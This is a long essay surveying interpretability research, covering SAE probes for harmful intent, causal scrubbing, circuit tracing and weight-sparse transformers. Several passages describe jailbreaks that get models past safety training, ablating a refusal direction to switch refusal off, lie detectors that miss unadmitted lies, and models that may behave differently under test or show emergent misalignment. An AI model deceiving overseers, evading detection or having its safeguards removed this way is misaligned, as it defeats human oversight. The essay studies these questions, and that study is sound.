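In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the DeepMind team's attempt to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. Some prompts included a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get a model past its safety training. A harmful request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked and the model complied.

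The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. They also made some harmless prompts look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to put a dangerous-looking request in capital letters. All the activations came from one layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters.

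An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, including cues that separate the training examples only by accident. The team predicted that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would pick up fewer of these cues and so work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it worked worse. Each score in the table is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

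| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Did not fit the training data | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

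The last row is a particular problem for the old measure, because what the reconstruction lost hardly mattered on familiar prompts but mattered more than 20 times as much on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two datasets responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed such cues before the final test, which also helped the linear probe. They might never have noticed the problem without the SAE, although other researchers had found similar cues with simpler methods.

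The team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs and keep them as one tool among others. The harmful-intent result alone would not have been enough to justify this. Other groups had reported failures at removing knowledge from models and at steering them, and the few clear successes were mostly in rather contrived settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs, though it did not rule out uses on other tasks. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote that paper, so its support is not entirely independent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

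### What the failure was evidence of

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the DeepMind team's experiment had tested. He thought it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might give no advantage to a probe that used only a few of them. Nanda replied that people want safety tools to detect harmful intent. He could have accepted a slightly worse score, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concept.

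Smith and colleagues were unsure what to conclude. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. The SAE may have missed concepts the model has. Or it may have represented the accidental cues as neatly as the real ones, so nothing steered the probe towards the real ones. Better training might fix an SAE that misses concepts, but it would not help if harmful intent is not a simple combination of them. They said afterwards that they had become more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

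A commenter argued that a better test of whether SAEs capture the model's concepts would be to use them to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. The model's own notion of harmful intent may differ slightly from the one people used to label the data, in which case a probe trained on those labels would reproduce them better than SAEs would.

Marks preferred tasks on which researchers know what they want to remove but can't collect data that isolate it. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and partly relied on gender. They read the SAE features and deleted those about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. But simply deleting gendered words turned out to work well too, so the result was weaker evidence for using SAEs than it had seemed. Marks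 accepts that this case was easier than he had thought, but still thinks the argument for SAEs holds for harder cases.

Later evidence has been mixed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind cited a study in which SAEs seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information in text, though they did worse when all the text was in English. It also credited SAEs and closely related tools with discoveries that nobody had set out to make, such as signs that models plan ahead. But SAEs did not beat the steering vector that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, although in 2024 the team would have predicted that SAEs would help with that sort of abstract concept.

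By testing a prediction on the harmful-intent task, the team learned that they were wrong, which a year of reconstruction scores had not shown them. They learned much less about why. The episode is therefore good evidence for testing tools on tasks, but rather weak evidence about whether researchers can eventually decompose a network into parts they understand.

### The stricter tests

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao replies that ambitious work already has good feedback and that its tests are far from saturated. He also led the 2024 work on GPT-4 that criticised the "loss recovered" metric and proposed a harder test.

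That test uses explanation-simulated activations. Researchers first write an explanation of when each SAE feature should be active, then predict the feature strengths from the explanations alone. They turn the predicted strengths back into activations, insert these into the model, and measure how well it predicts text. Loss recovered can be high even when nobody understands a single feature, but in this test the model's predictions get worse wherever an explanation is wrong or missing.

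The test also penalises explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", which someone might explain as a feature for the word "stop". If "stop" appears 1,000 times in a text and only 50 of those are in the right phrases, the explanation covers all 50 but wrongly predicts activity in the other 950. An older scoring method still rated such an explanation highly. In the new test, all 950 errors would go into the model. When the OpenAI researchers tried this on GPT-2 small, explanations made of short word patterns could account for more of the model than pairs of adjacent words do, though that is a low bar.

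Gao's other standard is causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about how the parts of a network work together. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates it with a network that receives three numbers. Suppose researchers think part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether at least one of those results is true. They also think part C and the third number are irrelevant.

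If they are right, swapping certain activations between inputs should not hurt the network's performance. For example, the first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so researchers can run the network on the first input but give A the activation it has on the second. They can't do this with B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. They can do it with D, since at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in both inputs. They can replace C's activation with the one from any input.

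Researchers work backwards from the output, making random swaps wherever the hypothesis permits them. They repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's average performance with and without the swaps. If A had been passing on the exact number and D had been using it, changing 5 to 8 would alter the result and performance would fall. Redwood Research prefers swapping activations to zeroing them because zeroing may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. A swap keeps the activation realistic and removes only its connection to the current input.

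Some wrong hypotheses can still pass, as Redwood acknowledges. Averaging the score over many inputs can also miss the rare behaviour that worries people about scheming. If a network behaves differently on one input in 100,000, a hypothesis that leaves out this behaviour will score almost as well as one that includes it, and just as well if the test data never include such an input.

According to Gao, every existing interpretability technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics that researchers can think of. He considers this healthy because researchers can use weaker metrics for now and move to stronger ones as they improve, much as AI developers made rapid progress on benchmarks without a settled definition of AGI. His own group's recent circuits pass a somewhat stricter test than the well-known 2022 circuit did, but not full causal scrubbing. Other researchers have built tests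 that published work can fail. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to existing circuits. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

Ambitious work does have tests it can fail, and it currently fails the hardest ones completely. But if every method scores zero, researchers can't use the score to choose between two methods or notice that one is improving. They have to measure progress on tests of medium difficulty, and Gao admits that they have little incentive to do so, because a circuit that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test. He wants the field to value rigour more, which may be hard to achieve.

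His reply also doesn't fully answer the DeepMind team's complaint. The team could ask what a rise from 0% to 20% on causal scrubbing would allow anyone to do, as it came to ask about reconstruction error. The higher score would at least be evidence of better understanding, which a lower reconstruction error often isn't, but its value for safety would still depend on how much understanding is needed.

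### When the proxy becomes the target

Proxy tasks have a different weakness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Google DeepMind illustrates this problem in its own approach with the lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. The problem can arise without anyone cheating. To use invented numbers, researchers might compare two detectors on a benchmark in which 90% of the lies come with an admission, then use the winner on a model that admits only 10% of its lies. If the winner catches only admissions, it will miss at least 90% of that model's lies.

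| | Admitted lies caught | Other lies caught | Benchmark score | Score on the later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Detector B | 80% | 50% | 77% | 53% |

The researchers would choose A. If they then spent a year tuning detectors on the same benchmark, they would probably get better at catching admissions and learn nothing about the other lies.

The team's remedy is to keep questioning the proxy and to test on different data. This would catch the error in the table if someone thought to include lies without admissions, but it protects less against differences that nobody has imagined. Even the team's favourite example is open to doubt, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been recognising fictional scenarios instead of tests.

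To validate a proxy properly, researchers would score several methods on it and then check whether the same methods did best on the real problem. They cannot take the second step for a model that does not exist yet. As a partial substitute, they could check whether the methods that did best on an older model still did best on a newer one. If they usually did, the proxies would be more credible, but only as long as each new generation differed from the last in familiar ways.

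The team assumes that if AGI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models. If they are very different, it says, almost all empirical safety research will lose value, including its own. This is a fair reply to critics who favour other experiments on current models, but it does not make the proxies more accurate. A commenter on the announcement suggested letting researchers work on problems with no good proxy if they could explain why a proxy should be hard to find and why the work was still likely to be worthwhile. This would allow work on competent schemers, but it would rely on arguments that other people find hard to check.

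Ambitious interpretability researchers also face this difficulty. A causal-scrubbing score on a small network is a proxy too, because they eventually want to understand a much larger one. Gao expects people to find flaws in his metrics as their scores improve, and then to replace the metrics. The DeepMind team says much the same about its tasks.

### What would change their minds

Smith and colleagues said they could imagine returning to SAE research if someone made significant progress on SAEs' main flaws or if they found an especially important and tractable direction. The team has nothing against complex methods that work, so it would probably be most persuaded by an ambitious method that solved a safety problem after researchers had seriously tried prompts, probes and steering. The team would presumably doubt proxy tasks themselves only if methods that did best on one generation of models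 repeatedly failed on the next.

Gao does not say what would make him give up, but his hope for an interpretable GPT-1 suggests a test. If years of well-funded work left the strict scores at zero even for a model that small, it would be hard to keep believing that the same programme could explain a frontier model. It would also count against him if researchers succeeded on GPT-1 but had to start again on GPT-2, since he expects them to learn from GPT-1 how to interpret GPT-2.

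To be convinced of progress, critics who think future models will be too different for today's proxies to apply would have to see tools keep working on new models without being rebuilt, and on problems that investigators had confirmed in some other way. Marks thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already, which would allow an earlier test. If he is right, repeated failures on present-day tasks are bad news for the ambitious programme as well as for SAEs. Anyone who disagrees needs to name some other result, short of full understanding, whose absence would persuade them to stop.

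## How far circuit-level work has got on large language models

A good enough circuit could be the intermediate result that ambitious researchers need. Google DeepMind's team and other critics think the ambitious programme has made too little progress, but Gao thinks progress since 2022 has been substantial. They are partly judging different things, because a circuit can improve in one way while getting worse in another.

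### What would count as traction

How far circuit-level work has got depends on the size of the model, the share of its behaviour that the explanation covers, how faithful the explanation is, and how much labour it takes. It is easy to do well on any one of these by ignoring the rest. For example, a network is a perfectly faithful description of itself, but nobody learns anything from it. So progress should mean improving on at least one of the four without losing about as much on the others.

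Faithfulness has two parts. If M is a score for how well the model does a task, then

sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole model)

necessity = 1 − M(model without the circuit) / M(whole model)

If the whole model scores 90, the circuit alone scores 81, and the model without the circuit scores 27, then sufficiency is 0.9 and necessity is 0.7.

These measures come from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). They also propose checking whether a finding holds when the random seed changes or the prompt is reworded, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They complain that researchers currently score different methods on incompatible metrics, so any comparison is rough.

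A small circuit often can't score well on both sufficiency and necessity. Suppose a model has two separate pathways that can each do the same task alone. A circuit that contains only one of them has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because the second pathway still does the task when researchers delete the first. Including both pathways fixes this but doubles the circuit's size, and researchers first have to discover that the second one exists. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, causes a similar problem. Barez and colleagues write that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, though they cite no evidence for that range.

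### From the 2022 circuit to automatic search

Accounts of this work usually start with the 2022 circuit that lets GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, finish a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* uses it to show how far the field has come. The circuit is large for a choice between two names. It has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it leaves out the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention.

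Researchers have since automated much of the search. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, cuts one connection at a time, and keeps the connection only if cutting it changes the score noticeably. It needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. A newer method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once from how steeply the score responds to each signal:

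effect ≈ slope × (signal on the normal input − signal on an altered input)

According to Barez and colleagues, this takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. For a model with 30,000 connections, that means three passes instead of up to 30,000.

The estimate is less reliable than actually cutting the connection, because it assumes the score changes linearly with the signal. For example, the score might rise with the signal until the signal reaches 1 and then stay flat. If the signal is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, cutting the connection lowers the score by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is 0 × 3 = 0, and the search may discard a connection that matters. Later variants improve the estimate, and one can find circuits for individual prompts written in ordinary language.

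Finding a circuit now takes much less compute, but the result is hard to understand. The search returns a list of attention heads and MLP layers, most of which don't correspond to anything a person can name.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to get circuits made of nameable parts out of existing models. Their method, which Anthropic published in March 2025, begins with a replacement model. They train a relative of the SAE, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what the MLP layers compute. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

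MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ total contribution of the active features from layers 1 to ℓ

Anthropic researchers trained replacement models with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's production models. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. That leaves a large gap, although the test was made harder by excluding tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, along with those it got wrong.

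The researchers close that gap separately for each prompt they study. They add error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns (which determine where each token gets information from) at their values in the original model. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the researchers built in this match, it is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

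Next comes the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which. The arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the strength

A(*s*→*t*) = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

and the total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine in ten features and other nodes, and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. What remains is often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which a researcher then groups by hand. The team tried grouping them automatically, but no method could handle every case.

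Finally, the researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

One example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The graph contains several parallel paths. One combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the rough size of the answer, using features for sums near 92. Together they give 95. This differs from the method of carrying the one taught in school, but other studies of arithmetic in language models have found similar collections of partial methods.

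Features that respond to a pair such as "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" provide an intermediate step that the model needs before it can represent a particular sum, such as 5. A feature switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so each number contributes separately. Suppose a feature that reads the two numbers directly switches on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the contributions for each of the first two pairs pass the threshold, those for at least one of the other two must as well, so the feature wrongly switches on for a sum of 4 or 6.

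To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36. The last-digit path collapsed, but the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as you would expect if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths are evidently real, but the researchers can't predict the exact effect of disrupting one.

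### What circuit tracing leaves out

The biggest gap is in explaining attention, because the graph follows information from one token to another but does not explain why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues also traced how their 18-layer model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", where the prompt already supplies the N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that it works mainly by changing where the model attends, which neither the graph nor their intervention tests can show, because both hold attention fixed. This could matter for scheming, since a model that behaves differently under test might do so partly by attending to different parts of its prompt.

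The intervention results are also slightly biased in the graph's favour. For each group of features in the acronym case, the researchers chose the range of layers where suppressing the group had the largest effect on the answer. This is a reasonable way to find where a group matters, but it makes the effects look stronger than an average choice of layers would. The researchers describe the agreement between the graph and the interventions as generally qualitative, with some deviations.

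*Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' notes on Anthropic's method, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. The figure is second-hand, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. The graphs are also harder to read, according to the notes, when a feature suppresses an output, which is a problem for anyone studying the outputs that a model suppresses.

An attribution graph also describes only one prompt. To get a general account, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the fixed weights between features, but superposition made these weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share the same limited space, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Some of the largest weights are therefore meaningless. Filtering the weights by how often the features occur together made many more connections readable. But besides removing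 noise, the filter also moved some extremely small weights to the top of the list.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models two months later, so other researchers don't have to build it themselves. Barez and colleagues estimate that training the transcoder still takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters, and say it is not yet feasible for the largest models.

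### Training a model to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They began by training new models in which almost every weight is zero, rather than studying existing ones. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

The training is ordinary except that after each update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually keeps fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. The models learned only from Python code.

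The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and for each task pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

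The test was also slightly stricter than the one for the 2022 circuit. In both cases, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values. In 2022 they averaged over sentences of the same type, so the averages could still contain information about the sentence type. The OpenAI researchers averaged over all the training text, which removes that information.

The simplest of their circuits closes a string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for the researchers to draw in full.

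A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough for a list inside a list. Knowing this lets us predict that the circuit will fail on long lists, because the average falls as more tokens follow the brackets. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the circuit gets both cases right after 12 tokens, when two opening brackets give 2/12 ≈ 0.17 and one gives 1/12 ≈ 0.08. After 40 tokens, two brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit treats a nested list as flat.

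The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also fool the sparse model into closing a flat list with two brackets by putting stray opening brackets in a comment above it. This is probably the best evidence so far for Gao's claim that understanding can warn developers before something fails, since the researchers had the explanation first and used it to predict the failures. However, the evidence covers only bracket matching in a very small model.

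Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three circuits by hand, which took roughly a researcher-day each, and they picked those three because they looked simple. Their confidence drops as the tasks get harder. They are confident in their explanation of the quotation mark circuit and reasonably confident in their explanation of the bracket circuit. They describe their explanation of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, as what they believe the model does.

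The circuits also become harder to separate from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections, and minor components left out of the explanation add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without already knowing which task to look for. That would be a serious limitation for finding hidden objectives, because auditors don't know in advance what they are.

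Working through one circuit takes only a researcher-day, but nobody knows how many separate behaviours a language model has. If there were 100,000 of this size, one person working through 250 a year would need 400 years. The researchers hope that AI will do most of this work and that sparse circuits will give it something simpler to describe.

Gao had admitted that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in his group's chosen circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), has since strengthened the case that these models are interpretable in general. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. However, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining weights individually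 does not yet explain how the model uses them.

### The gap between new models and existing ones

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could reduce this a lot, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they say their method can't fully explain a frontier model. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

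Nobody is going to deploy such a model as a product, so its circuits matter for safety only if they reveal something about the models people do use. Sparse and dense models might solve the same problem differently. Sparse training rules out the tangled solutions that make dense models hard to read, and dense models may well use those solutions because they are efficient. The bracket failure is some evidence that sparse and dense models share mechanisms. They also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but two models can do that without working in the same way.

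The researchers train the sparse model together with a dense one. At each layer, a "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They train the pair to keep predicting text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If this works, researchers can find a readable feature in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change to the dense model.

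Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. Changing the feature for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. In a second task, they tried to make the model end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line. The probability moved in the right direction, but less steeply. They call these results preliminary, which is fair, since a small change that works on two tasks doesn't show that the sparse model explains the dense one.

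### Fewer than 1,500 parameters

A complete account of a model is a much stricter standard than a good circuit, and is hard to meet even for tiny models. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, which studies alignment theory, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of uninterpreted models. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while GPT-2 small has more than 80,000 times as many.

That looks bad for a programme that hopes to understand frontier models. But few people may have tried, and the lack of an interpretation so far doesn't show that one is impossible. The number of parameters may also be a poor guide to difficulty. When Gao and colleagues made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and easier to interpret, apparently because they had more room to keep things separate. A model with very few parameters may have to use each of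 them for several purposes, so it could be harder to explain, parameter for parameter, than a larger model trained to be readable.

Still, researchers can inspect every number in a model this small and try it on as many inputs as they like, so if they can't explain it completely, limited access or computing power can't be the reason. One commenter on Gao's essay wants the field to go back to single-layer models and understand those fully before moving on to two layers and then four. AlgZoo suggests that the first steps of that plan could take a long time.

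It can also be hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team published an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. Such revision is normal in science, and the later accounts were presumably better, but anyone who had used the 2023 explanation to rule something out would have relied on an incomplete account.

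### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition aims for something like the readability of sparse models without training a new one. Researchers take a matrix of weights *W* from an existing model and write it as a sum of simpler pieces:

*W* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into pieces, chosen so that only a few matter on any given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits up the activations, which the model computes using those weights. If parameter decomposition works, each piece should correspond to something the model has learned to do, and researchers could read a circuit from the pieces in use.

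Goodfire's *Research* page lists *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, both led by Lucius Bushnaq, so the approach now extends to language models. It doesn't seem to have settled how to divide a dense model's weights in an interpretable way. Two months after the second paper, the researchers who studied individual sparse weights still said the field had yet to identify such a method. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* followed in August 2026.

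Some of Goodfire's other 2026 work is about the geometry of representations, including steering a network along curved surfaces instead of straight lines. If concepts often have curved shapes, a method that looks for separate directions may split one concept into many pieces, making the circuit look more complicated than the computation is.

Anthropic has meanwhile been looking for a coarser view in at least some of its work. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an SAE that works on the average of a whole turn of conversation instead of on each token. If 100 features are active at a time, an ordinary SAE produces 30,000 activations to interpret for a 300-token reply, and the new one produces 100. In one example, a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-level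 SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

The researchers used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare turn-level features with ordinary ones. It chose the turn-level features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-level features and 95% with ordinary ones. Anthropic calls the work preliminary and mentions attribution graphs only as something researchers might build later. Turn-level features should make long transcripts easier to audit, but they lose detail about how the model computed its answer, which circuit work is supposed to supply.

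### A long road, or no sign of scaling

| | Model | Behaviour covered | Faithfulness | Labour and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit (2022) | GPT-2 small | One behaviour, without the MLP layers | Tested against averages from similar sentences | Over two dozen attention heads to interpret |
| Circuit tracing (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One prompt at a time; reportedly about 25% give satisfying insight | Interventions mostly agree, with attention held fixed | Costly transcoder, then grouping by hand |
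| Weight-sparse transformers (2025) | New models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 20 simple tasks, three interpreted by hand | Necessary and sufficient, but short of causal scrubbing | About a researcher-day per circuit; 100–1,000 times the compute |
| AlgZoo (2026) | Fewer than 1,500 parameters | Uninterpreted at release | No complete explanation to test | Unknown |

An optimist would say that a lot has improved in only three years. Gao says his group can explain behaviours about as complex as the one studied in 2022 with half a dozen channels and neurons, whereas the 2022 circuit had some 1,500 channels. He admits the comparison is awkward because his group trained new models to be readable, but he expects the techniques to extend to existing ones. Circuit tracing went from a research model to a production model within a single project. On this view, the two methods address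 the same problem, one starting with models trained to be readable and the other with existing models, and AlgZoo supplies practice problems.

The same table also supports a pessimistic reading. The method that has been applied to a large model leaves out attention and often gives no satisfying answer, while the rigorous method works only on small, specially trained models. Gao describes circuit tracing as trading some rigour for scale. If that trade-off is permanent, improving either method won't produce one that is both rigorous and usable on large models. Gao and colleagues accept that, even on optimistic assumptions, their circuits for complex behaviour in capable models would be extremely large. They also allow that such models may produce complex behaviour in ways that have no simple description.

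Newer model designs make circuit-level work harder. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains from 8 to more than 256 small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. When researchers change an activation to see what it does, they may also change which experts the router picks in later layers, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Weight-sparse training has shown traction as defined above, so the claim that no ambitious route has done so is wrong. It made circuits about 16 times smaller for the same quality of prediction, and it passed a slightly stricter test than the 2022 circuit did. It required more compute, but compute is easier to obtain than understanding. The narrower claim that nobody has shown traction toward a complete account of a large model still holds. Circuit tracing explains part of a large model's behaviour on some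 prompts, and there is no trend yet in the share of behaviour it explains.

Gao and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help decide between the two readings. Researchers could train a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or goal pursuit, rather than try to explain a whole frontier model. They concede that this may not amount to ambitious reverse-engineering, and in practice it would look much like pragmatic work. It would also require training examples of real deception, which are scarce.

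## Whether applied work has produced general understanding

Researchers may learn something about models in general even from work on one narrow behaviour. Google DeepMind's team argues that applying methods leads to understanding, but the team learned mostly about a tool from its main example, the work on SAEs. The claim needs examples of applied projects that revealed something general about the models themselves.

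A finding about one model on one dataset is weak evidence of general understanding. The evidence is stronger if the finding holds in other models, predicts the effect of an intervention that researchers had not used to find it, and survives tests meant to rule out simpler explanations. Barez and colleagues report similar calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could prove wrong. What prompted the work also matters, because a general finding that began as pure curiosity shows that interpretability can produce understanding, but not that applied work does.

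### Five findings about behaviour

Chat models learn to turn down harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones. This gave them a direction *r*, which they scaled to length 1 and removed from the activations:

*a*′ = *a* − (*r·a*)*r*

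The model then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and adding *r* made it refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also found that some nonsense strings that people use to jailbreak models suppress the same direction. So the finding does very well on the first two criteria.

It does less well on the third. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several independent directions that can each control refusal. Removing *r* still reliably switches refusal off, but this reveals little about how refusal works. In particular, *r* doesn't explain how a model decides that a request is harmful.

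Research on hallucination, also a practical problem, identified features that track whether a model knows about something. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) looked for SAE features that separated familiar from unfamiliar films, cities, songs and athletes. It found them in a base model, before chat training, and showed that the same features affected whether the chat version declined to answer. The base model's features therefore helped predict the chat model's behavior, which suggests that chat training made use of something already there. However, the study leaves out the many things a model only partly knows, where much hallucination presumably happens.

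Venhoff and Arcuschin's hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model recovered up to 91% of the difference in performance on maths problems, while steering only about 12% of the tokens. If the base model scored 50% and the reasoning model 80%, for example, the hybrid would score about 77%. This suggests that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The researchers tried several pairs of models, so the finding is fairly general, at least for maths. But the reasoning model chose when to steer. Steering the base model to check its work right after a mistake reveals that there is a mistake, so some of the recovered performance may come from the reasoning model's judgement about the answer.

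Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad data makes a model misbehave widely, is probably the best example for the pragmatists. It surprised and alarmed researchers, who wanted to know why it happened. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature that had become more active normally responds to morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. This suggests that the model had learned to play a type of person rather than just to give bad advice. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) took a direction from one misaligned version of a Qwen model and used it to suppress misbehaviour in versions trained on different data.

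The "Assistant" direction that Christina Lu and colleagues found also passes at least two of the tests. The researchers found it in three open models from different companies when they had each model play hundreds of characters, and keeping a model near the Assistant end of this direction made it harder to talk into harmful behaviour. But Lu's group explored first and found its practical questions later, so the finding supports the value of exploration at least as much as that of application.

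Applied work has therefore produced some general facts, but nearly all have the same form: a model has a direction for some property, and changing that direction changes the model's behaviour.

### A discovery that began with a question about consciousness

Anthropic published a finding with a much wider scope in July 2026. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that a language model keeps a small set of representations that it can put into words and reason with, and does much more processing that it can't report.

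According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the project started from the observation that people can usually describe their conscious thoughts but not their unconscious processing. It did not start from a safety problem. The researchers looked for representations in Claude that the model could likewise describe. They also drew predictions from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it through a shared channel to many specialised systems. They take no position on whether Claude feels anything.

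To find these representations they built the Jacobian lens. They measured how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J* = average of (change at the final layer ÷ tiny change at this layer)

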